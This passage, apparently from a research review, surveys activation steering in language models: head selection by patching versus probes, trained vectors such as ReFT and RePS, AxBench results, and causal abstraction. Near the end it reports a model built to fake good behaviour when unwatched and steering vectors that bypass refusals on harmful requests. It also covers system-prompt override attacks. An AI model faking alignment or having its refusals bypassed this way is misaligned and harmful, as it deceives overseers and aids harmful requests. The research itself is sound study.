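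Averaged over everything, the success rate was 0.40 for both kinds of patching, 0.34 for probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for knockouts. Splitting the results by way of steering shows where the advantage comes from:

| Way of steering | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
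| Mean steering | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ReFT (trained) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Most of the gap between patching and probes comes from steering with the difference in means. For the other two ways of steering, the gap is only one to three points. Knockouts look useless overall but beat probes under difference-in-means steering, so their low average reflects that way of steering as much as the knockouts themselves. Attribution patching matches activation patching throughout and takes much less compute.

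Probes beat both kinds of patching in 5 of the 27 combinations of model, task and way of steering. The three widest margins all came with mean steering: 0.45 against 0.20 for verse on Qwen, 0.33 against 0.13 for verse on SOLAR, and 0.61 against 0.46 for sycophancy on SOLAR. The other two cases were both refusal on OLMo.

In significance tests of each combination, at least one causal ranking beat the baseline in 94% of comparisons with the difference in means, 78% with mean steering and 44% with ReFT. These percentages somewhat overstate the advantage of causal rankings, which had three chances to win each comparison. The figure is probably lowest for ReFT because training can adapt the intervention to whichever heads are chosen. If so, measuring causal effects is most useful for steering methods that don't require training.

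These figures come from the February 2026 version. The abstract of the April revision still reports that the method outperforms probes "when steering with a sparse set of attention heads", but gives no new numbers.

Success carried over unevenly from the original data to other datasets for the same behaviours. Using the best settings for each model and task, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues got success rates of 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and only 10% to 30% for sycophancy. Sycophancy had been the easiest of the three on the original data, where steering even a random 3% of Qwen's heads could reach 100% success. The original pairs differ in whether the user loves or hates a poem, so they may mostly identify heads that carry the user's sentiment, which other forms of sycophancy may not depend on.

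*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It found that only 4 of the top 10 heads behind agreement with a specific answer the user favours were also in the top 10 behind giving way to a vague objection. Several of the heads involved in giving way strongly encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A causal ranking may therefore be accurate for the inputs used to compute it but a poor guide to other inputs grouped under the same label.

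### When hundreds of probes are perfect

Ranking heads by probe accuracy can fail when too many of them tie for first place. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this in *RealControlBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, when they applied ITI to five simple instructions, such as writing in lowercase or ending with "Hope this helps!". The positive examples were questions with the instruction attached, and the negative examples were the same questions without it. On each task, between 643 and 745 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads classified all 40 validation examples correctly. ITI was supposed to pick the best 48, so its choice depended entirely on the rule for breaking ties.

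With the fixed ending, probes on 650 heads were perfectly accurate, but steering the chosen 48 never produced an acceptable answer with the required sentence. Cai and colleagues suspect that the probes used a shortcut. The extra sentence in the positive prompts probably affects activations throughout the model, so a probe can detect it even in a head that plays no part in carrying out the instruction. A larger validation set would break some of the ties (with 40 examples, one mistake lowers accuracy by 2.5 points), but it would rank heads by how well a probe can detect the instruction in them.

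Patching avoids the ties because it measures a continuous quantity. It should also give a low score to a head that merely registers the instruction. Cai and colleagues recommend choosing heads by the effect of interventions on held-out examples, as a test of their explanation. Until someone runs that test on these tasks, other causes of the failure, such as a poor steering direction, remain possible.

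Probe accuracy is a better guide to where to steer when the classes are harder to tell apart. Genadi and colleagues used it to choose attention heads, and steering those heads reduced sycophancy. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes concentrated their attention on the later part of the conversation, where the user disagrees, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread theirs more evenly. The ranking seems to reflect a real difference in function, although it was made without measuring any effect on the output.

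### Predicting a head's effect from the weights

Even attribution patching needs contrasting inputs and a backward pass. Direct logit attribution is cheaper still. The residual stream is a sum, and the model computes its logits by multiplying the final sum by a matrix, so (ignoring normalisation) each head contributes a separate term to the logit of every token. For token y, that term is

w_y · W_O o

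where o is the head's output, W_O maps it into the residual stream and w_y is the row of the final matrix that belongs to y. This measures only the path that leads straight from the head to the output. It leaves out whatever later layers do with the head's contribution.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use it for conflicts between a system prompt and a user, for example when the system prompt requires English and the user asks for French. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its term splits into a part from the system's instruction and a part from the user's. If the user's part is larger by some margin, they multiply the vectors the head reads from the system's instruction by 3.5 and those from the user's by 0.25. They choose the heads afresh for each prompt, using only the run the model has to do anyway.

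On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the rate of following the system prompt from an average of 8% to 82% over four versions of the test. The comparison with other choices of heads is unusually thorough:

| Heads edited | Follows the system prompt | Output collapses into repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by direct logit attribution | 82% | 0.02% |
| Chosen by gradient × activation | 82% | 0.02% |
| All | 83% | 0.29% |
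| A random half | 62% | 0.35% |
| All except the chosen ones | 10% | 0.38% |

Editing only the heads that the method leaves out barely steers the model, which is good evidence that the chosen heads produce the steering effect. Gradient × activation, a close relative of attribution patching, includes effects that pass through later layers but does no better, so the direct path seems to be enough for this task. Editing every head works just as well on the main measure but makes collapse 14 times as frequent, though it still occurs in only about 3 answers in 1,000.

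*COMPASS* applies the same arithmetic to the steering vector instead of the head's ordinary output. As in ITI, each head has a unit direction θ, here from incorrect towards correct attempts, and a standard deviation σ along it. Steering a head with strength 1 adds the fixed vector

δ = W_O σθ

to the residual stream. The researchers also compare the first tokens of correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers tend to begin with "To" (as in "To find the total"), and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. If Δp is the difference between the two distributions of first tokens and W_U is the final matrix, then the score of a head is

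s = (W_UᵀΔp) · δ

A high score means that steering this head should make the model more likely to begin its answer the way it begins correct ones.

The score predicts the effect of an intervention without running one. Steered runs come only later, to set the strength and check the choice of layers. Because the score leaves out later layers, it can't reliably compare heads at different depths, so the method uses only heads in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the last two layers of Qwen3-4B. There the direct path accounts for most of what a head can do, so the prediction should be fairly accurate, but the method is likely to miss heads that work through earlier layers.

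Steering eight heads raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 67% to 84%. In a separate run, steering only the best head produced more than half of the gain. The steered answers contain short derivations, so the vector seems to work mainly by making the model start a calculation.

ITI lowered accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. But the ITI baseline in *COMPASS* also steers along the probe's weights, which are usually a worse direction than the difference in means, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of heads. A fairer comparison keeps the direction and the layers the same and picks eight heads at random. On 500 harder problems, Llama got 40.8% without steering, 41.1% with random heads and 45.0% with the chosen heads. This favors the chosen heads, but a gap of four points on 500 problems could be partly luck.

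In another comparison, the choice of criterion made less difference. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) selects small units of the model by how consistently their activation changes across contrast pairs, and argues that such a change translates directly into a change in the logits. On Gemma2-9B-it, this method scored 84.0, less than a point above the 83.1 for units chosen by the size of the activation difference. Random units scored 79.1.

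### Two other effects that researchers call causal

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, select individual dimensions of the residual stream. They train a steering vector v on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and alongside it a mask k that switches off dimensions the vector can do without. The steered activation is

h + α(k ⊙ v)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Training penalises a large mask, so a dimension survives if it helps to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones by more than the penalty. The effect that decides the matter is thus an effect on the training loss, which the method estimates by gradients for all dimensions together.

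The masked vectors kept 97% to 100% of the full vector's score on three behaviours. For power-seeking, the masked vector scored 2.87 and the full vector 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 4. These percentages compare raw scores rather than changes from the unsteered model, so they understate the loss. The masks also kept more dimensions than intended. In the power-seeking runs, they kept about a third whether the target was 10%, 20% or 30%. Still, the result shows that a good deal of a trained vector is unnecessary for steering.

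Doan and colleagues also report that a mask with 27% of the dimensions captures 94% of the effect of steering. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because they measured the effect as the change in activations one layer later, not as a change in what the model writes. The residual stream is a running sum, so anything added to a dimension at layer 15 is still there at layer 16 unless that layer cancels it. The change would therefore be concentrated in the masked dimensions even if the mask had nothing to do with the behaviour.

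Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, intervene on the model's weights. They train a LoRA, a small add-on to the model, on texts in one style, such as explanations for experts. Then they run the model on the same input with and without the LoRA, record how the activations differ, and combine these differences into a vector for steering the original model. Because the input is the same both times, its topic largely cancels out, so they don't need matched expert and beginner versions of each text.

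This measures how a change in weights affects activations, but not how those activations affect the output. It is therefore a causal way to get a cleaner direction, but isn't enough by itself to choose where to steer. The comparison between the two runs helped moderately. Without it, the difficulty rating of expert-level explanations fell from 8.4 to 7.9 and their accuracy rating from 8.6 to 8.0. Averaging the activations over all tokens of the answer mattered far more. Without that, the difficulty rating fell to 4.3.

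### Whether good steering needs localisation

The experiments of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also contain the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with their own view. On Qwen, they steered every head with the difference in means. At a strength of 1, this succeeded on 94% of prompts for refusal, 100% for sycophancy and 94% for verse, and at a strength of 2, verse reached 100%. When they steered only up to 10% of the heads, chosen by activation patching, the best results were 90%, 100% and 82%. They acknowledge that steering all heads gives equivalent control on some models and tasks.

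Random heads also did well if there were enough of them and the strength was high. The best setting with up to 10% of heads reached 94% for refusal and 98% for verse. With at most 5% of heads, the picture changes: activation patching still reached 90% and 80%, and random heads only 68% and 20%. (The random baseline is noisy. For verse at the highest strength, success jumped from 0% with 5% of the heads to 98% with 6%, then fell to 38% with 7%, so a lot depends on the draw.)

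Choosing heads by measured causal effect allows control with few heads and gives some tolerance for a badly chosen strength. When all heads were steered towards refusal, doubling the strength from 1 to 2 cut success from 94% to 6%. The averages of 0.40 and 0.34 cover strengths from 1 to 10, so methods that work over a wide range score higher. Someone who can tune the strength carefully may care less about this, but the difference in repetitive output that Zeng and colleagues found suggests that a smaller intervention is sometimes also safer.

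Earlier work on editing facts gave a similar result. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added noise to the model's representation of "Eiffel Tower", then restored one clean activation at a time. The activations that brought back the right answer were mostly in the middle layers, and editing the weights there changed the fact.

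In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts which layer is best to edit and found that it has almost no predictive value. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had shown little effect, and knowing which layer tends to be best on average was a much better guide. They changed weights, not activations, so their result doesn't automatically apply to steering. But it undermines the reasoning that the best place to change a behaviour is where the model normally produces it, and the case for steering there rests on the same reasoning.

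A component's indirect effect under patching can differ from its effect under steering because patching moves the component between two values that it takes on real inputs, whereas steering can push it in any direction and much further. *Causal Abstraction* describes the extreme case, an activation with the same value for every possible input. Patching it never has any effect, because the old and new values are identical, but steering it might still change the output a great deal. A low indirect effect therefore shows that a component doesn't normally carry the difference between the two requests, but not whether steering it would be useful.

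Defenders of localisation can reply that the targets so far have been simple, such as whether a model refuses or complies, or writes verse or prose. A concept that is present almost everywhere in a model may well respond to steering almost everywhere. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect that steering all heads will stop working for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once or controlling a concept that the model represents only weakly. If two concepts share many heads, a vector for one will disturb the other, so it should help to know which heads carry only one of them.

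This is plausible, but they offer it as a hope and don't test it. The other head-selection experiments described here don't test it either, because each steers towards a single target. A researcher could test it directly by taking two behaviours that interfere with each other when all heads are steered, and steering a separate set of heads for each. The researcher would then check whether sets chosen by patching reduce the interference more than random sets of the same size.

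## The case for training the intervention on the output it should produce

Choosing attention heads by causal effect helped least when Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered with ReFT, probably because training can adapt an intervention to whichever heads it acts on. Training can also determine the steering direction. A researcher collects replies that the model should give, then uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes them likely. The vector only has to produce the right replies without making the model worse in other ways, so the researcher doesn't need to claim that it represents a concept such as honesty or verse.

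### What goes into the loss

Let x be an instruction and y* the reply the model should give. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the steering vector v to minimise

−Σ log p(y*|x; do(h := h + αv)) + λP(v)

The first term falls as the steered model gives the desired replies more probability. The second penalises other changes, and λ sets its weight. *PIVOT* (2026), a method for steering language models that act as tutors, penalises the length of the vector and also applies a hard cap. Another option is to penalise the KL divergence between the predictions of the steered and unsteered models, which is zero when they agree and grows as they diverge.

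The method is causal in the sense that the loss depends on the intervention's effect. A difference in means can include a signal that merely accompanies capitulation, such as the obscurity of the question, but training pushes v toward that signal only if adding it makes the desired reply more likely.

But the method doesn't model any mechanism, so the researcher ends up with a vector that works on the training instructions without knowing which later components respond to it. Confounding is also possible, as with contrast pairs. If the less deferential replies in the training data also happen to be curter, raising their probability makes the model curter as well as less deferential.

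### Two refinements

Representation finetuning (ReFT), which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the fixed vector with a small function of the current activation. The strongest version, LoReFT, makes the update

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where the r rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors. Rh gives the activation's coordinates along these r directions, and Wh + b gives the coordinates that training has found to work better. The update swaps one set for the other and leaves the rest of the activation alone. With one direction and W = 0, it simply sets the activation to the value b along that direction, whatever it was before. A steering vector would instead shift every activation by the same amount.

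Preference training changes the loss instead. Each instruction x comes with a reply y_c that contains the concept and a reply y that doesn't, so whatever the two replies share gives training little to work with. The bidirectional method BiPO, which Cao and colleagues published in 2024, compares how far steering raises the probability of each:

Δ = log [p_v(y_c|x) / p(y_c|x)] − log [p_v(y|x) / p(y|x)]

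Here p_v is the steered model and p the unsteered one. The loss is −log σ(αβΔ), with β fixed at a small value. The strength α varies at random between −1 and 1 during training, and a negative α reverses which reply is preferred.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that comparing with the unsteered model holds the vector back. A programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is extremely unlikely to begin with, so a vector that stays close to the original model will struggle to produce one. Their method, RePS, drops the comparison and divides by the lengths |y_c| and |y| of the replies:

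Δ⁺ = (β/|y_c|) log p_v(y_c|x) − (1/|y|) log p_v(y|x)

The weight β is now the gap between the unsteered log-probabilities of y and y_c, or 1 if the gap is less than 1. If these are −40 and −100, β is 60, and the first term counts for far more than the second, so RePS comes close to plain likelihood training on the desired reply. A second part of the loss trains the model to prefer y when any positive component of the activation along v is removed, so the same vector can also suppress the concept.

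### What AxBench found

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares these methods with prompting and with untrained directions. Its four sets of 500 concepts come from the automatically generated labels of SAE features in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A typical concept is "terms related to online gambling and casinos". Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain it. The steered model then answers ten new instructions. The researchers use five to choose the steering strength and report the score on the other five.

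Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't score well by repeating the word "casino". These are the averages over the four sets:

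| Method | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Plain trained vector | 0.026 |

ReFT-r1 is a single trained vector that has to detect the concept as well as steer the model. During training, the steering strength depends on how strongly the vector detects the concept.

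Prompting ranked first, and SAE features did badly even though the concepts came from the features' own labels. The plain trained vector came last, which is more awkward for the case for training because this vector is the method in its simplest form, fitted by likelihood alone. It did far worse than a difference in means, which requires no training.

The weakness seems to have been in how the researchers trained the vector. Wu and colleagues returned to the same concepts with the same kind of loss, but varied the strength at random during training and searched more widely for good settings. The average score for a single vector rose to 0.65. Their other results make it possible to compare the form of the intervention with the loss used to fit it:

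| Loss | Single vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| RePS | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The training loss matters much more than the form of the intervention. One vector trained with RePS scores within 0.05 of LoReFT, which acts on four layers with four directions each. On larger Gemma-3 models, the vector outperforms LoReFT. At 27 billion parameters it scores 1.269, compared with 0.982 for LoRA and 0.436 for LoReFT, though Wu and colleagues suspect that more tuning would help the other two. At that size, the advantage of RePS over plain likelihood shrinks to 0.04, and prompting still scores highest, at 1.547.

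A trained intervention still has to be applied at a good layer. Wu and colleagues found large differences between layers, and they tuned each combination of loss and method with 72 to 168 training runs. After training, adding one vector to a model with 7 billion parameters increases the computation by only about 0.0002%, according to Stanford NLP's *On representation steering*.

A trained vector has one clear advantage over a prompt: a user can't talk the model out of it. Wu and colleagues tested 20 rules about what a model must not write, while the user told it to ignore its system prompt. On the largest model, suppression by prompt scored at most 0.275, and suppression by vector scored 0.734. Prompting did better in a separate test without such attacks, scoring 1.258 against the vector's 1.031 at suppressing the benchmark's ordinary concepts.

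### Whether the comparison was fair to untrained directions

The difference in means depends on careful contrast pairs, and the original *AxBench* data doesn't contain any. Its examples with and without a concept answer different instructions. Those with the concept come from the concept's own genre, such as code, while those without it come from all genres. For a programming concept, the difference in means will therefore partly point towards code in general. Likelihood training should suffer less, because the instruction already asks for code, so making code more likely does little to improve the training objective.

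Wu and colleagues created proper pairs by adding a reply without the concept to each instruction, but they copied the difference-in-means score from the original benchmark, so the gap between 0.24 and 0.72 reflects better data as well as training. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports a narrower gap on a different task, writing at a given level of Bloom's taxonomy (a classification of learning goals). For the level "Understand", CAA scored 0.752 on the same scale, direct optimisation of the activations scored 0.907, and optimisation of sparse features scored 0.950.

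SAE features also steer better when researchers choose them more carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, ignored the automatic labels and matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts. A feature active on most posts tagged "baseball" and on few others gets that label. Steering with the best matches came close to the benchmark's LoRA score on several of the forums.

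The comparison somewhat favors the features, because the LoRA score comes from the benchmark's original concepts, which are harder than topics like baseball. Prompting also scored higher on the easier topics. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate strength for each feature, which the original test didn't allow. One step in their procedure keeps only features with a measurable influence on the output, and their most interesting result is that leaving this step out made little difference. Features they had chosen purely by correlation had the effects that their labels suggested.

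Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, go further by steering without a trained dictionary. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. They chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most and what they contribute to the output, then steered with those neurons' fixed vectors. This worked about as well as trained methods. Together, these results weaken the claim that good steering requires optimisation, but not the narrower claim that trained vectors beat a difference in means computed from mediocre data.

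### Training the strength, and training on rewards

A researcher can also train only part of the intervention. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) analyses an edit that GPT-6 Astra made to the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to improve its mathematics. The small model tended to get stuck in loops. Astra wrote short synthetic texts with and without repetition and used them to build a direction for looping. The edit amounts to steering along this direction with a strength that depends on the current activation. Training a second vector to set the strength, while keeping the direction fixed, improved the model further.

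*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains the direction and strength together and gets the best concept scores when the strength starts large and has a higher learning rate than the direction. It also points out that the benchmark's training data contains examples of the concept but nothing about the trade-off between including the concept and following the instruction, which counts for a third of the grade. Optimising an intervention's effect on the output helps only with the effects that the training examples cover.

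A researcher who can recognise good behaviour but can't write down the ideal reply can use a reward instead of examples. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) lets the system act, scores each attempt, and adjusts the vector to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers tested it in a grid world where the agent should take the upper route. With 16 attempts to learn from, the probability of taking that route was 0.86 with steering and 0.91 with fine-tuning. With 64 attempts, it was 0.85 and 0.73. Neither method improved steadily with more data, so the results don't clearly favour either. How well steering worked also depended heavily on where in the network the researchers applied it.

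### One direction for four tasks

People who steer with vectors often assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activations. In 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic split the hypothesis into two claims. The first, composition as addition, is that the network represents two concepts together as the sum of their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a longer vector represents more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present. If both hold, a researcher can strengthen a concept by raising α and combine two concepts by adding their vectors.

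In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained vectors that break both rules in ordinary language models. The loss combined the likelihood of the desired replies with a KL penalty. In the first experiment, Hewitt found a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding αᵢv steers the model towards task i and none of the others. One task is negative sentiment, so at its strength, a request for a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop should get a gloomy answer. At another strength, the same vector produces a different behaviour, not just a gloomier or more cheerful answer.

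The second experiment used two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer for a different task on their own. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, steers for a third task unrelated to either.

A made-up example shows how a network can respond like this. Let t be the distance that steering moves an activation along v, and let ReLU(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, a common rule for how neurons respond. Three neurons can compute

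ReLU(t − 1) − 2 ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3)

which is zero up to t = 1, rises to 1 at t = 2, and is zero again from t = 3 onwards. If a behaviour depends on this quantity, it appears at one strength and disappears at higher ones. Similarly, if a and b are the amounts of two vectors, ReLU(a + b − 1) is zero when either amount is 1 and the other 0, but it is 1 when both are 1. With thousands of neurons in every layer, training has plenty of such responses to exploit.

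Wu and colleagues successfully trained each vector to produce the same concept at every positive strength they sampled. Hewitt trained for a different task at each of four strengths, and that worked too. Orderly scaling in a trained vector may therefore reflect the training more than how the model represents the concept.

### Whether trained vectors are unnatural

Defenders of the hypothesis can object that gradient descent will find any direction that produces the desired output, including directions along which the activations hardly vary on ordinary text. On this view, Hewitt's vectors show what an optimiser can force a network to do. A difference in means or an SAE feature, which comes from activations the model produced itself, might still scale and add as the hypothesis predicts.

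Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call the other vectors more natural. An average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and nobody has settled what should count as a basic feature. Hewitt also argues that vectors found by gradient descent steer better, with less damage to quality and less interference between behaviours, citing Cao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and a companion piece, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. Anyone who thinks the distinction is crucial should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

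The appeal to performance is the weaker part of the reply. A trained vector could steer better because training isn't confined to the directions that the model normally uses. The evidence for better performance is also mixed. When Wu and colleagues tested the BiPO vectors of Cao and colleagues, they scored 0.19, below the 0.24 for the difference in means. The demand for a definition seems fair, though, because without one "unnatural" could be applied to any vector that behaves inconveniently.

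Hewitt acknowledges that some directions may well be linear. But the experiments rule out the common inference that a vector's direction *is* a concept because the vector steers towards that concept at one strength. A researcher who wants to use another strength, or to combine two vectors, has to test that setting separately.

Vectors trained on a single example offer some evidence against the idea that optimisation only finds quirks. Researchers tested such vectors on a model that Clymer and colleagues had built in 2024 to fake good behaviour. It chose harmful actions when a prompt implied that nobody was watching and harmless ones otherwise. Adding the best vector, trained on one prompt where the model behaved well, turned 93% of harmless choices into harmful ones. Subtracting it turned 83% of harmful choices into harmless ones. A CAA vector had made the model choose the harmful action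 whether it was added or subtracted.

A second test used vectors to stop models from refusing harmful requests. The researchers trained one vector on a single request to make Llama-3.1-8B likely to begin its reply with a compliant phrase. With this vector, the model complied with 93% of the requests in a standard test. When they instead forced every reply to start with a similar phrase, without steering, it complied with only 30%. The vector must therefore do more than promote the words it was trained on, and its effect is unlikely to be a quirk of the training prompt, since it carried over to so many other requests.

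Such success depends heavily on the training example. Of 24 vectors for Gemma-2-2B, the best made the model comply with 97% of requests, but only three exceeded 70%. Vectors trained on different examples also had very low cosine similarity with one another, so even if a vector reliably stops refusals, that doesn't show it is the model's direction for refusal.

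## The case for identifying causal variables before steering

If two vectors that stop refusals point in different directions but both pass every test a researcher can think of, the tests give no reason to prefer either one, and the vectors may still have different effects on new kinds of requests. Because of this problem, the most demanding view of steering is that control carries over reliably only if the evidence singles out the variable being changed. On this view, researchers should find out which variables the evidence can identify before steering.

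### What the evidence can pick out

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their claims in the vocabulary of causal inference. An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. For sycophancy, it might be the change in how often a model capitulates, over a stated range of conversations, when researchers set an activation to a given value. An *intervention class* is the set of manipulations the claim covers, such as adding multiples of one vector at layer 15. An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available observations and interventions can't distinguish. The evidence identifies an estimand if every hypothesis consistent with that evidence gives the estimand the same value.

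One illustration uses two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them leaves both in the same equivalence class, and a researcher needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, what researchers can identify in a language model depends on what they can do to it.

This is also why evidence from one of Pearl's levels doesn't settle questions at the next. An activation that correlates with capitulation may cause it or merely share a cause with it, and researchers can tell which by setting the activation by hand.

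Similarly, an intervention's average effect doesn't establish the counterfactual, which is how a particular conversation would have gone without the intervention. If a model gives in in half of all conversations both with and without an intervention, the intervention may have changed nothing, or it may have reversed the outcome of every conversation. Rerunning each conversation would distinguish these cases, but the average over prompts is the same in both.

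This argument limits what researchers can conclude from a successful steering vector. If changing α changes the output, the vector can be used to influence the behaviour. The claim that the model *represents* honesty along that vector is stronger, and Joshi and colleagues would also want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of text, leaves other behaviours unchanged and combines properly with the rest of the model's computation. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as going beyond what the method had established. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

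Identifying causal variables first could let researchers predict when steering will fail. Suppose a vector lowers capitulation by 40 percentage points on easy questions and by 10 on obscure ones. On a test set with 80% easy questions, the average reduction is 34 points. If only 20% of the questions in real use are easy, it falls to 16. A researcher who knows that difficulty matters can work out the second figure in advance, which isn't possible from the average alone. In causal inference, the theory of transportability gives conditions under which an effect measured in one population holds in another.

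How fully the causal variables must be identified depends on the task, so the requirement is less strict than it may sound. Joshi and colleagues suggest that editing individual facts requires separating every variable from every other, while steering may only require finding the right subspace, a small block of directions that together represent the concept.

### Causal abstraction

One way to identify a variable is to write down what the model might be computing and check whether the network's internals behave accordingly. In 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues did this with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a simple task. The model reads a price range and a price, and answers "Yes" if the price is in the range. A natural causal model has two intermediate variables:

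L = 1 if the price is at least the lower limit, otherwise 0

U = 1 if the price is at most the upper limit, otherwise 0

The answer is "Yes" if both are 1.

To test whether the network has a counterpart of L, the researcher uses an interchange intervention. This takes two inputs, a base and a source, and swaps the value of L from the source into the base. The researcher makes the swap in the causal model to get a prediction, then makes the corresponding swap in the network's activations and compares the answers. Let the range be 5 to 8 dollars and the source price 6, so that L = 1 and U = 1 in the source:

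| Base price | L and U in the base | Answer before the swap | Predicted answer after swapping L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 1, 0 | No | No |

The second row matters as much as the first, because swapping directions that carry the finished answer rather than L would produce "Yes" in both rows. A steering test that only measured whether the vector can produce a "Yes" would not distinguish between the two kinds of direction.

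The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher also has to find the directions that hold it. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues published in 2024, finds them by gradient descent. Let the rows of R be perpendicular unit vectors. The swap replaces the base activation with

h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

which gives it the source's coordinates along these directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R until the network's answers after the swap match the causal model's predictions as often as possible. The share of matches on new pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy. Wu, Geiger and colleagues found that Alpaca's activations matched a causal model with two yes-or-no variables of this kind, and that the alignment held up when they changed the inputs and instructions.

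Even perfect accuracy identifies only a subspace. Rotating the rows of R among themselves leaves RᵀR, and therefore every swap, unchanged, so the rows have no individual meaning. Identifying the subspace could be enough by the standard that Joshi and colleagues propose for steering.

The need for a causal model at the outset is a bigger obstacle. A causal model is easy to write for a price range, but nobody has one for politeness or for the many things people mean by honesty. A flexible search can also succeed through directions the language model doesn't normally use, which is a known hazard of patching subspaces.

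*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, lists better steering of language models among the practical benefits of causal abstraction. LoReFT illustrates the connection by making the same edit as distributed alignment search, but with trained coordinates instead of those from a source input, and without a causal model. Its success is evidence that editing a subspace is a good way to steer, but provides little evidence about whether a researcher must first identify what the subspace represents.

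### Recovering concepts from what varies

Research on causal representation learning assumes that unknown variables generated the data, and studies when an algorithm can recover them without being given a causal model of the task. No algorithm can do this without further assumptions, because if one autoencoder reconstructs activations perfectly, so does another whose encoder mixes the latent variables and whose decoder unmixes them. A variable that represents sentiment in one solution may represent a mix of sentiment and topic in another. Training an SAE to have sparse activity rules out some solutions, but doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

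Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, get further by encoding differences between activations. Take the phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". They involve five concepts, but only three change from one to the other. If c lists the strengths of all the concepts and the model represents them linearly, then

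z = Ac

where z is the activation and each column of A is the direction of one concept. The difference between two activations is therefore

Δz = A Δc

and every concept that stays the same drops out. This helps because a model may have far more concepts than dimensions, which makes recovering all of c from z hopeless. The sparse shift autoencoder only has to recover the concepts that change somewhere in the data. It encodes Δz into a few latent variables and decodes them again, minimising the reconstruction error under a limit on how many latents are active on average. The columns of the decoder then serve as steering vectors.

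The researchers prove that this recovers the changing concepts, up to their order and scale, under four assumptions. The representation must be linear. The directions of the changing concepts must be linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than dimensions. The changes must span all of these concepts. Finally, for any two of the concepts, one must change without the other in some pairs, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. The method doesn't require knowing which concepts changed in which pair.

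A small example shows what sparsity contributes. Suppose sentiment and topic change by

(2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3), (0, 1)

in four pairs of texts. The true description has four nonzero entries. An autoencoder that used the sum and the difference of the two concepts as its latents would reconstruct the data equally well, but both latents would be active in all four pairs, which makes eight nonzero entries. The limit on activity rules this solution out. Now let both concepts change in every pair:

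(2, 3), (−1, 2), (1, −4)

The true description and the description by sum and difference both have six nonzero entries, so sparsity no longer favours the true one. The vector the autoencoder learns for "sentiment" may therefore change the topic too. If topic always changed in exact proportion to sentiment, a single latent would describe the data completely, and steering with it would always change both. Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic as their example of this failure in *Position*. They consider it a strength of the theory that it shows researchers which assumption to check and what will go wrong if that assumption is false.

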